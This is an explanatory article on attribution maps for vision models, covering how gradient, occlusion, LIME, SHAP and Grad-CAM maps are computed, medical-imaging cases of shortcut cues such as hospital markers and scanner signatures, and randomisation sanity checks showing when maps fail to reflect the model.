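# When explanations mislead auditors of vision systems in medicine, driving and content moderation

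## Attribution maps and the claims they are used to support

An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heat map, scores each part of an input image for its contribution to a model's output. Software usually draws it as a layer of colour over the image, with red where the score is high. Attribution maps are one kind of post-hoc explanation, which is computed after training for a model with no built-in explanation.

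Attribution maps are widely used in medicine. Bhati, Neha and Amiruzzaman (2024), in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques*, list uses on retinal scans, chest X-rays with signs of heart failure and X-rays of children's elbows. Developers of driving systems and of software that screens online content also produce these maps. The maps are appealing because if the colour sits on the fracture, the model appears to have found the fracture. How well a map supports a developer's claim depends on how the software computed the colours and on exactly what the developer is claiming.

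### From pixels to a score

An image reaches the model as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three for a colour image. The network that Zeiler and Fergus (2013) examined in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* is typical of the classifiers that most maps explain. It takes an image 224 pixels square and slides 96 filters across it, each a 7 by 7 grid of weights. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds the results, which gives a high number where the image resembles the filter's pattern. It then sets negative results to zero (an operation called ReLU, for rectified linear unit) and keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The resulting grids, called feature maps, go to the next layer, which repeats the process. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and later ones to objects and parts of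 objects, such as keyboards and dog faces. The last layers combine these responses into one number per class, the class score, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities.

Training adjusts a model's weights until its outputs fit the labels, whether or not the features it uses are relevant to the task. A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) give the example of a highway behind a car. They point out that a model can rely on such a cue and still score very well on test images from the same source, because the cue predicts the label there too. A hospital tag on an X-ray can also be a spurious cue if most of the sick patients come from one hospital.

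### Maps from gradients

Write S(x) for the class score of an image x, and xᵢ for the value of pixel i. The simplest map is the gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied to deep networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*:

scoreᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

The saliency value at pixel i measures how fast the class score would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter or darker. Computing the map takes only one backward pass through the network. Because the map shows the absolute value of the gradient, a pixel that counts against the class looks the same as one that counts for it.

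Gradient times input multiplies that rate, with its sign, by the pixel's actual value:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

The gradient and gradient times input can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two investments, one returning 1.05 times the stake and the other 10 times. The gradient ranks the tenfold investment first. But if someone puts $100,000 into the lower-return investment and $1,000 into the other, they contribute $105,000 and $10,000 to the final capital, so gradient times input reverses the ranking. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) uses "sensitivity" for the gradient and "saliency" for gradient times input.

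Both have trouble with flat stretches. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, take the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the input plainly made the difference between an output of 0 and an output of 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image x′, often all black, and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the real image:

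scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores then add up exactly to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness, but someone has to choose the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets a score of zero even if the model relies on it. This is a problem for chest X-rays, where air is black and a collapsed lung shows up as a dark region.

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), works on the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead of on pixels. Call the k-th feature map Aᵏ, with Z cells:

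αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its average gradient, then adds the weighted maps to show where the patterns that raise the class score occur. A ReLU discards everything that counts against the class. In the networks used in the original paper, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which the software stretches over the picture. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a block 16 pixels across, so a small marker and the tissue beside it may well share a colour.

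### Maps from hiding parts of the image

Other methods treat the model as a box with an input and an output. Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced, slides a grey square over the image and records the drop:

score of a patch = S(x) − S(x with the patch hidden)

When Zeiler and Fergus covered the face of a Pomeranian with a gray square in a photograph that also contained a ball, the network's probability for "Pomeranian" fell sharply and its top prediction became "tennis ball". Maps made this way are straightforward to interpret, but Ancona and colleagues show that they change as the square grows.

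LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, hides many patches at once. The software cuts the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, and records the model's output f(z) for each altered copy z. It then looks for a simple linear model g, with one weight per patch, that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z′ lists which patches are still visible and π(z) gives more importance to copies close to the original. The fitted weights are the map. Ribeiro and colleagues are frank about a limit here: a model that labels sepia photographs "retro" has no patch to blame. The characteristic contrast of one hospital's scanner would be a cue of that sort, and no colouring of regions would pick it out.

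SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for splitting a joint payoff among players. In the version of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the score of part i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)!/M! × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

Here M is the number of parts, S is a set of visible parts without part i, and the sum runs over all such sets. This is equivalent to revealing the parts one by one in every possible order and averaging how much the output changes when part i appears. Twenty parts have over a million combinations, so software samples them. This method also needs a definition of "hidden", for which Lundberg and Lee use the average over other data.

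These choices can change the answer even when nobody makes a mistake. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses a model that multiplies two inputs, x₁ × x₂, with both equal to 1. Integrated Gradients gives each input half the credit from a baseline of (0, 0), but gives x₂ all the credit from a baseline of (1, 0). Occlusion would give each input full credit, since hiding either one reduces the output to zero. Sarpong and Commey also compare six methods on four tasks and report a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. A map is therefore hard to interpret if its method and baseline aren't given.

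### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model's output depends on, and plausible if it looks right to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against confusing the two, and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can convince people whether or not the model's answer is right.

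Ancona and colleagues compared two attribution maps for an image of a handwritten zero. Integrated Gradients highlighted the empty middle of the digit, which a person would expect to matter, while the occlusion map was more scattered. They then deleted pixels in the order each map ranked them. At first, deleting the pixels ranked by occlusion changed the output more, but after about twenty deletions the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect. Neither map was simply the correct one, and looking at them would not have shown which pixels mattered more to the output.

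The faithfulness of an attribution map cannot be measured directly. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion as their reference and found a rank correlation of 0.254 for Grad-CAM over 2,510 images, against 0.168 for an older method, guided backpropagation. The comparison supports their conclusion that Grad-CAM was the more faithful of the two, but 0.254 is weak agreement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because researchers rely on indirect measures that can disagree.

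### Three claims and a worked example

A developer may offer a map in support of any of these claims:

- this prediction used the lesion;
- the model uses nothing improper on any image;
- this prediction is correct.

Ribeiro and colleagues drew part of this distinction when they separated trusting a prediction from trusting a model, and noted that an explanation can fit the model's behaviour near one image without fitting it elsewhere. A toy model makes the gap visible even when the map is perfectly faithful. Suppose a classifier looks for a lesion and a hospital tag, each either present (1) or absent (0), and computes

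z = 3 × lesion + 4 × tag − 2

It flags the image when z is above 0. Now take an image with a lesion and no tag. The score is 3 − 2 = 1, so the model flags it, and rightly. Here is what the methods give, assuming for SHAP that one image in five in the comparison data has a lesion and one in ten has a tag:

| Method | Lesion | Tag | What the examiner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 4 | weights |
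| Gradient times input | 3 | 0 | weights |
| Integrated Gradients, blank baseline | 3 | 0 | weights |
| Occlusion or LIME | 3 | 0 | outputs |
| SHAP, average baseline | 2.4 | −0.4 | outputs |

For this image, gradient times input assigns all the attribution to the lesion. Hiding the lesion lowers z to −2 and removes the flag, so the claim that the model used the lesion for this prediction is correct.

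The claim about every image is false. An image with a tag and no lesion gets z = 4 − 2 = 2, so the model flags it wrongly, and with more confidence than in the correct flag above. The map of the lesion image could not have revealed this, because an absent tag contributes nothing to that score. Grad-CAM has the same gap, because a tag detector in the last layer that stays at zero adds nothing to the map, however large its weight. SHAP does register the absent tag, as the −0.4, because it compares the image with an average one that contains a tenth of a tag. The −0.4 disappears if the software instead fills hidden patches from neighbouring pixels, as LIME can.

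None of the formulas includes the true diagnosis, so they don't measure correctness. If an old scar triggers the lesion detector, the flag is wrong, but the numbers in the table don't change.

An attribution map can still provide evidence against a claim about how a model treats every image. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search, and it reached 82% accuracy on test images. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The team then counted the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the training set and retrained the network, accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set. One revealing image is enough to start such an investigation, but even many maps that reveal no problem don't show how the model behaves on untested images.

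In the linear toy model, the plain gradient shows the tag's weight of 4 even for images without a tag, because the gradient of a linear model is its weights, which are the same for every image. In a deep network, the gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes around the given image, and Simonyan and colleagues say that the linear reasoning does not apply directly. A small change to the toy model makes the gradient miss the tag. If t runs from 0 (no tag) to 1 (a complete tag), and 4 × ReLU(2t − 1) replaces 4 × tag, the scores with and without a tag stay the same, including the false flag. But at t = 0 the detector is off and a faint trace of a tag does not switch it on, so the gradient for the tag is zero.

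### Who the auditor is, and what access each has

Here, an auditor is anyone who must judge a model before or during use: a regulator, a hospital, a safety engineer, an outside examiner, or a notified body (an organisation that an EU country designates to assess products such as medical devices before sale). Contracts and law determine what each auditor can see, so the pairings below are typical but can vary.

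A hospital that buys a finished product can usually run its own images and see the outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this "black-box" access is the minimum for any audit, since it yields concrete evidence about the specific system. It is enough for occlusion, which, as *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) notes, requires no knowledge of the model's structure, weights or gradients. It is also enough for LIME, the sampling versions of SHAP, and tests that paste a tag onto a clean image. The results depend heavily on whether the product returns a score or only a yes or no. For an image with both lesion and tag, the toy model's z is 5. Hiding the lesion lowers z to 2 and hiding the tag lowers it to 1, but the answer is "yes" in both cases, so an occlusion map built from yes-or-no answers is blank.

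Regulators and notified bodies often work from a file the developer has prepared, and its maps may be their only evidence of how the model behaves on particular images. This puts them in a weaker position than the hospital. A developer could submit accurate maps for a hundred lesion images without tags, and the file would contain no sign of the problem.

The developer's own safety engineers normally have the full weights, and an outside examiner may get them by agreement. With the weights, an auditor can compute all the maps above and run a randomisation test, which replaces trained weights with random ones to see whether the map changes. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's internal test results. This may be more useful than the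 weights for finding spurious cues, because an auditor who can count how often the tag and the diagnosis occur together in the training images knows which cue to test for before computing any map.

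## Wrong cues in medical imaging models and what the maps showed

Technicians place a small metal token in the corner of a chest X-ray's field of view to mark the patient's left or right side, and these tokens often differ between hospitals, much like the hospital tag in the toy classifier. A map can show this cue because the token sits in one place. Maps have done much worse with cues such as a scanner's contrast or noise, which are spread across the whole image.

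### Markers and ink

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient care network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images reached 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana, which supplied no training data.

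The Indiana figure is uncertain because it rests on 39 cases of pneumonia, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at the X-ray, is a cruder but more informative comparison, and it gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai images. The trained model's AUC on the combined images was 0.931. When all the images came from one hospital, so that knowing the hospital was no help, its AUC fell to 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

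Zech and colleagues then varied the link between hospital and disease, and found that a stronger link made the model look better in the internal test but perform worse elsewhere. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing the rate at each hospital. With equal rates, the model scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 internally and 0.641 in Indiana.

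Zech and colleagues made the maps for a network trained to identify the hospital, not for the pneumonia model, though later papers often cite the study as a case where a map revealed the cue. The network identified the hospital correctly for 99.95% of NIH images. The maps had a grid of 49 cells, and in a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 cells were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% confidence. The metal token stood out only after the team subtracted the average score from every cell. A reviewer who saw only the adjusted map would probably have recommended cropping out the tokens, but most of the remaining cells would still have been enough to identify the hospital. The evidence that the pneumonia model used the hospital comes from the AUCs.

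Maps did help to expose a cue in the diagnostic model itself in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020). The study copied the way several research groups had built COVID-19 detectors early in the pandemic. The 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific publications and other online sources, and the negatives came from a collection of 112,120 NIH images. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images, where positives and negatives came from more similar sources, showed the same kind of drop when tested on the first set.

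DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images. Some maps highlighted the lungs, which is where a radiologist would look. The maps also frequently highlighted the side markers, the edges of the image, the diaphragm, and arrows that appeared only in the positive source. In one positive X-ray, the diaphragm was the only highlighted region.

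The team then tested whether the markers affected the model's prediction by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. As a control, the team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and the markers had a significantly larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57.

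This is the best case for maps in the medical literature covered here. The maps suggested which cues to test, and the swaps confirmed them. But a file with only the maps that highlighted the lungs would have looked reassuring. DeGrave and colleagues also warn against relying on external validation alone, because patients' positioning differed in the same way in both datasets and could have raised the external score too. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) likewise found COVID-19 models that were accurate on sources seen in training and poor on others.

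Ink on the skin is another cue with a definite location. Surgeons mark skin before an operation, so ink may well have appeared alongside suspicious lesions in the training photographs. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), by Julia Winkler and colleagues at Heidelberg, tested a melanoma classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) reports that the markings raised the melanoma scores of harmless moles and increased the false-positive rate. The comparison of marked with unmarked skin ties the ink to the errors. A map highlighting the ink would give a reviewer good reason to object, but a map of an unmarked mole would show no sign of the problem, as with the toy classifier's tag.

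### Cues that cover the whole image

A tiny X-ray of four pixels is enough to show why some cues have no location. Let the pixels be air (0), lung (0.2), soft tissue (0.4) and bone (1). Suppose that one scanner makes brighter images than another, and that a model recognises the scanner by the average brightness:

S = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/4

The gradient is 0.25 at every pixel, so a gradient map is one flat colour. Gradient times input gives 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. The bone gets the highest score, although nothing in the model detects bone. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and occlusion with a black square give the same four numbers.

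Contrast can mislead a reader of the plain gradient as well. If the model measures how far the pixels spread around their average m,

S = Σ (xᵢ − m)²/4

then m is 0.4 and the absolute gradients are 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0.3. Bone and air stand out, because they are furthest from the average. A model that measures sharpness compares neighbouring pixels, so its map would be strongest along edges: the ribs, the outline of the heart or, on a hip X-ray, the fracture line. A radiologist could easily mistake any of these maps for a sensible reading of the anatomy.

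*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to detect particular shortcuts in real collections of COVID-19 X-rays. It reports that sharpness and contrast both separated positive from negative images in COVIDx, an early open collection. Three collections curated by medical professionals had neither problem.

Zech and colleagues found a whole-image cue within a single hospital. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images in inverted colours, so that air looked white. The team noticed this only when they inspected the images manually. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a diagnostic model could use the inversion to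 help predict pneumonia even if it was trained only on Mount Sinai images.

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) studied the same problem in 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai's health system. Its image model predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.78. Other models trained on the same images predicted which scanner had taken the X-ray (AUC 1.00) and whether the doctor had ordered it as a priority (0.79). Department, scanner and other facts about the hospital's process alone predicted fracture better than the image model did, with an AUC of 0.89.

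To find out what the fracture model depended on, they left the images alone and changed the comparison group. For each X-ray with a fracture they chose one without a fracture from a similar patient, and they made the match stricter in steps:

| How the patients were matched | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
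| Also scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model did no better than guessing (the confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.58). The drop can't be attributed to the scanner alone, because the last matching step added several variables at once. In this study, the X-ray predicted the scanner perfectly. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on detecting shortcuts, misreports this as scanner identity predicting fracture labels perfectly.

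Badgeley and colleagues got this result by matching patients, without an attribution map or external data. We can only guess what a map would have shown, but a scanner's signature covers the hip as well as the background, so colour on the hip joint could have come from a model that used the fracture or one that used the scanner. Another model, built by Gale and colleagues in Australia, kept an AUC of 0.99 when its patients were matched, though there were fewer recorded variables to match on. That model first cropped the image to the hip joint and kept it at a much higher resolution. It also had more fractures to learn from.

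Matching patients by scanner make and model may not be precise enough. *Medical AI Exploits Hardware Signatures To Fake Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a Scientific Reports study of photoacoustic imaging, which sends light into tissue and records the ultrasound that comes back. The researchers used images from four devices and two studies of peripheral artery disease. Their networks identified the individual device with 100% accuracy, and even machines of the same model left distinct signatures. When the researchers correlated device with health status, the disease classifiers used the device as a shortcut. An auditor who matched patients by scanner model would miss this, and would need an identifier for each machine, such as a serial number. Yesil recommends explanation techniques and bias evaluations as part of the remedy. For faint noise that covers the frame, testing the classifier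 on images of sick and healthy people from the same device seems more likely to reveal the shortcut than explanation techniques.

### When the map gives nothing to object to

The most thorough failed search for a cue's location comes from Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from three collections of chest X-rays, each with more than 220,000 images. For Black patients, the AUCs were 0.94 to 0.99 on the collection used for training and 0.96 to 0.98 on the others. Radiologists generally believe they can't see race on an X-ray, so there was no anatomical region to compare the maps with.

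Gichoya and colleagues call the maps "non-contributory" because no region consistently drove the predictions. When the team covered the regions the maps highlighted, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above, so those regions mattered but much of the information was elsewhere. Removing any one square of a 3 by 3 grid made little difference, and in most cases a single square was almost as good as the whole image. The networks kept working on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

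A reviewer with only these maps would have had nothing definite to report, and might have taken the lack of a suspicious region as a good sign. The study shows that information about race is available to a diagnostic model, but not that such a model uses it. Gichoya and colleagues recommend comparing a model's performance across racial groups, sexes and ages. They also tested whether body mass index, disease labels and several other factors could explain how models predict race, and none predicted it nearly as well as the images did. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, however, reports that race predictions from heart ultrasound carried over poorly between institutions and seemed to work through known confounders. Both results could be right, since the two studies used different kinds of images.

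Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained standard networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided refried beans or beer. Medical Independent (2025) quotes AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The dataset came from an American osteoarthritis project and contained more than 25,000 images, according to Medical Economics' *AI thinks it can tell whether you drink beer*. A knee X-ray should not show either habit, so the results suggested that the networks were using other cues, probably differences in equipment and clinical site. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

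Hill and colleagues made attribution maps. In the examples in InDepthNH's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, one from each clinical site, the highlighted area changes from image to image. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a 2026 paper on the language people use about AI, calls the maps spurious. This is obvious because no part of a knee shows whether someone dislikes beer. If the label had been early arthritis, the same maps might have been accepted as a finding, and the AUCs would not have looked absurd.

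### Does a better-looking map mean a better model?

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) came to doubt that a map's agreement with the anatomy is a good measure of a model's safety. They had started by assuming that it was. Reviewers often use this agreement as a rough score, and consider a model safer the more colour the map shows inside the lungs.

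The researchers first used artificial images in which the class depended on the number of crosses. In training, a small box in a bottom corner also indicated the class, but in the test images it indicated the wrong one. An ordinary network relied on the box and got an AUC of 0. When the researchers trained networks to ignore everything outside the crosses, the maps shifted away from the box and performance improved as well.

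The results for X-rays were less clear. In one experiment, the team took images with and without an enlarged heart from an NIH collection and a Spanish one. In the training data, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from the Spanish collection, and the team reversed this pattern in the test data. The model's AUC was 0.70, against 0.93 for a model trained and tested without the link between site and disease. The team scored the maps by intersection over union, which divides the area shared by two regions by their combined area. The target region was just a circle that left out the edges of the image. Overlap was 0.48 for the model trained without the link and 0.40 for the one trained with it, a small difference given the large drop in AUC.

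The second experiment had a stricter target, since experts had drawn boxes around the signs of pneumonia. This time the misleading cue was the view, meaning whether the X-ray beam entered from the patient's front or back. The team also tried training methods meant to keep the network's attention inside the boxes. One of them, GradMask, penalises gradients outside the boxes. Another, ActDiff, penalises any difference between the network's internal response to the original and to a copy with a scrambled background. These are the results for plain gradient maps:

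| Training | AUC | Overlap with experts' boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, misleading cue | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| ActDiff, misleading cue | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask, misleading cue | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary, no misleading cue | 0.76 | 0.17 |

GradMask produced a model that performed no better than chance, yet its maps overlapped with the boxes as much as the sound model's did. ActDiff greatly improved performance, although the overlap fell slightly. Ranking these models by their maps would have put the GradMask model level with the best one and ActDiff last.

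Averaged over 500 test images, the maps did show more reliance on the shoulders and abdomen in the ordinary model trained with the misleading view. An auditor who can compute maps for hundreds of images might notice this, but one who receives only a handful probably would not. Viviano and colleagues note that their datasets were small and the shifts between training and test were severe, so they do not claim that no relationship exists in other settings.

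A wrong cue can lie inside the region that experts marked. *Mask of Truth*, which covers parts of medical images to see what a model still needs, gives the example of a glaucoma model that could focus on the correct region in photographs of the back of the eye without using the correct feature there. The map may accurately show where the information came from, but a reviewer would be wrong to assume that the model used that part of the eye as a doctor would.

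### How common the problem is

Nobody has a good figure for how many medical imaging models depend on such cues. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, by Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, comes closest to a survey of the field. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) The paper reviewed 173 papers from 2010 to 2024, analysed 37 in detail, and found that most machine learning studies in medical imaging neither report shortcuts nor test for them. That makes it impossible to work out a rate. The famous failures can't provide one either, because researchers chose them when something looked wrong or when they had set up the problem themselves.

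Only the melanoma classifier was a marketed product. The others were research models built for different purposes. DeGrave and colleagues imitated published COVID-19 detectors, so their result bears fairly directly on those detectors. Viviano and colleagues deliberately built the misleading link into their training data, and Hill and colleagues chose labels that can't be determined from a knee. These studies show that ordinary training methods can produce the failure, but not that a particular device on sale has it, and some models, such as Gale's fracture model, pass.

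Recent papers still treat shortcut learning as a problem. *RoentMod*, a 2026 paper on chest X-rays, lists markers of hospital or care setting, patient demographics and medical devices such as pacemakers among its established causes. *SHORTKIT-ML* adds that a shortcut in a large pre-trained model can carry over into all the tasks developers adapt it to. A hospital could therefore buy two products from different companies, both built on the same model, and get the same hidden cue in each.

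## Checking that a map depends on the model

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture. It uses no training data and no model, so its output can't explain a model's prediction. But when Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared edge pictures with attribution maps of the same photographs in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, some of the maps looked strikingly like the edges. People expect a bird classifier to use the shape of the bird, and an edge detector draws that shape. On a chest X-ray, it would outline the anatomy, and its output would resemble the attribution map of a model that measures sharpness.

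Adebayo and colleagues proposed two randomisation tests to catch maps that don't depend on the model. In both, the tester ruins what the model has learned and checks whether the map changes. A map that stays the same can't be evidence of what the model learned.

### The two tests

The first test ruins the weights:

1. Compute the map of an image with the trained model.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
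3. Randomise the next layer down as well, recompute the map, and carry on until no trained weights are left.
4. At every step, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

Adebayo and colleagues ran this cascade in 17 steps on Inception v3, which classifies everyday photographs, and on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

They used several measures of similarity. Rank correlation sorts the pixels of each map by score and compares the two orders, giving 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. They calculated it on both the signed scores and their absolute values, since many heat maps drop the sign. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch and gives 1 for identical maps. As a baseline, they also compared gradient maps with random noise, and every measure came out within 0.002 of zero.

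In the second test, the tester shuffles the labels across the training images and trains a new model until it fits more than 95% of them, which it can only do by memorising. On new images, this model does no better than guessing. If its maps look like those of the properly trained model, the maps can't be explaining how images relate to labels. Unlike the first test, this one requires the training data and a full training run, so the developer would probably have to do it.

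The table includes guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | map changes | map changes and breaks up |
| Guided backpropagation | no change | some change, but the map still covers the digit |
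| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | map looks similar, but signed rank correlation drops to about zero | signs change, but the digit stays visible |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, failed too. In a medical example, a network had learned to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. Its guided backpropagation map was almost indistinguishable from that of a network with completely random weights.

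Two of these results need qualifying. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that kept the guided maps identical when early layers were randomized. The bug may also have affected the bone-age example. The corrected maps still stay the same when only the last layer is randomized. Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the measure. On Inception v3, the structural similarity of its maps stayed among the highest, along with that of the two guided methods that failed.

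### Why some maps barely change

The toy classifier from earlier (z = 3 × lesion + 4 × tag − 2) shows why a gradient times input map can look the same after the model's weights are randomised. On an image with a lesion and no tag, the method gives the lesion 3 and the tag 0. With random weights, say −1 and 2, it gives −1 and 0. Once the software rescales the colours, the two maps differ only in the lesion's sign. If it also takes absolute values, they are identical, with all the colour on the lesion. The absent tag scores zero whatever the weights are, because its input is zero. Similarly, a white digit on a black background stays visible under any weights, because the black pixels have a value of zero.

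Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason, which Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out mathematically. Take a patch of two pixels, one bright and one dark: (1, 0). Suppose the first layer has two copies each of the filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two kinds respond positively to the patch, and the ReLU switches the others off. Suppose also that the next layer gives one copy of each filter a weight of 1 and the other a weight of −1. The ordinary gradient adds up the active filters with these weights:

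(1, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, −1) − (1, −1) = (0, 0)

Guided backpropagation drops the negative terms:

(1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0)

This is the original patch, only brighter. With random weights, the ordinary gradient doesn't cancel exactly and leaves noise. The guided version still returns something close to the picture, because every filter that survives points roughly towards the patch. Nie and colleagues proved this for a random network with enough filters, on the order of a thousand for small colour filters. In a trained VGG-16 network, the guided map of a tabby cat also stayed almost the same when they computed it for other, randomly chosen classes.

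Sixt and colleagues found a third mechanism in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and its relatives. LRP starts from the class score and shares it out among the neurons of the layer below, in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this down to the pixels. One popular rule counts only positive contributions. Imagine two neurons per layer, where each passes three quarters of its share to the neuron below it and one quarter to the other. Let the score for "cat" start as (1, 0) and the score for "dog" as (0, 1):

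| Layers passed | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| 4 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) |
| 10 | (0.5005, 0.4995) | (0.4995, 0.5005) |

Sixt and colleagues proved that long products of non-negative matrices converge, under mild conditions, to a matrix that sends every input in the same direction. After ten layers, the maps for cat and dog are practically the same, although the last layer is the one that distinguishes cats from dogs.

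Their experiments on 200 photographs agree with the theory. They compared each map for the correct class with a map for a random class. The structural similarity between the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods that converge, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. For the converging methods, similarity also stayed near 1 in the cascade test, even with convolutional layers randomised. Among the tested methods that replace the gradient with their own rule, only DeepLIFT passed. It lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, and when they removed that feature, it converged as well. Occlusion, LIME, SHAP and plain gradients don't have this particular fault.

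*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) partly defends these maps. It argues that they show the input information the network used rather than scoring the inputs, and it notes that such methods have helped to detect spurious correlations. Even if that is right, an auditor shouldn't use such a map to explain why a model chose "malignant" over "benign", because the map would look much the same for either answer.

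### Can the task make a method fail?

Each picture in the digit collection contains only a single digit. A trained network's map should highlight the digit, and a random network's map may too, since there is nothing else to respond to. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the similarity between the two maps may come from the task, so it reveals little about the mapping method.

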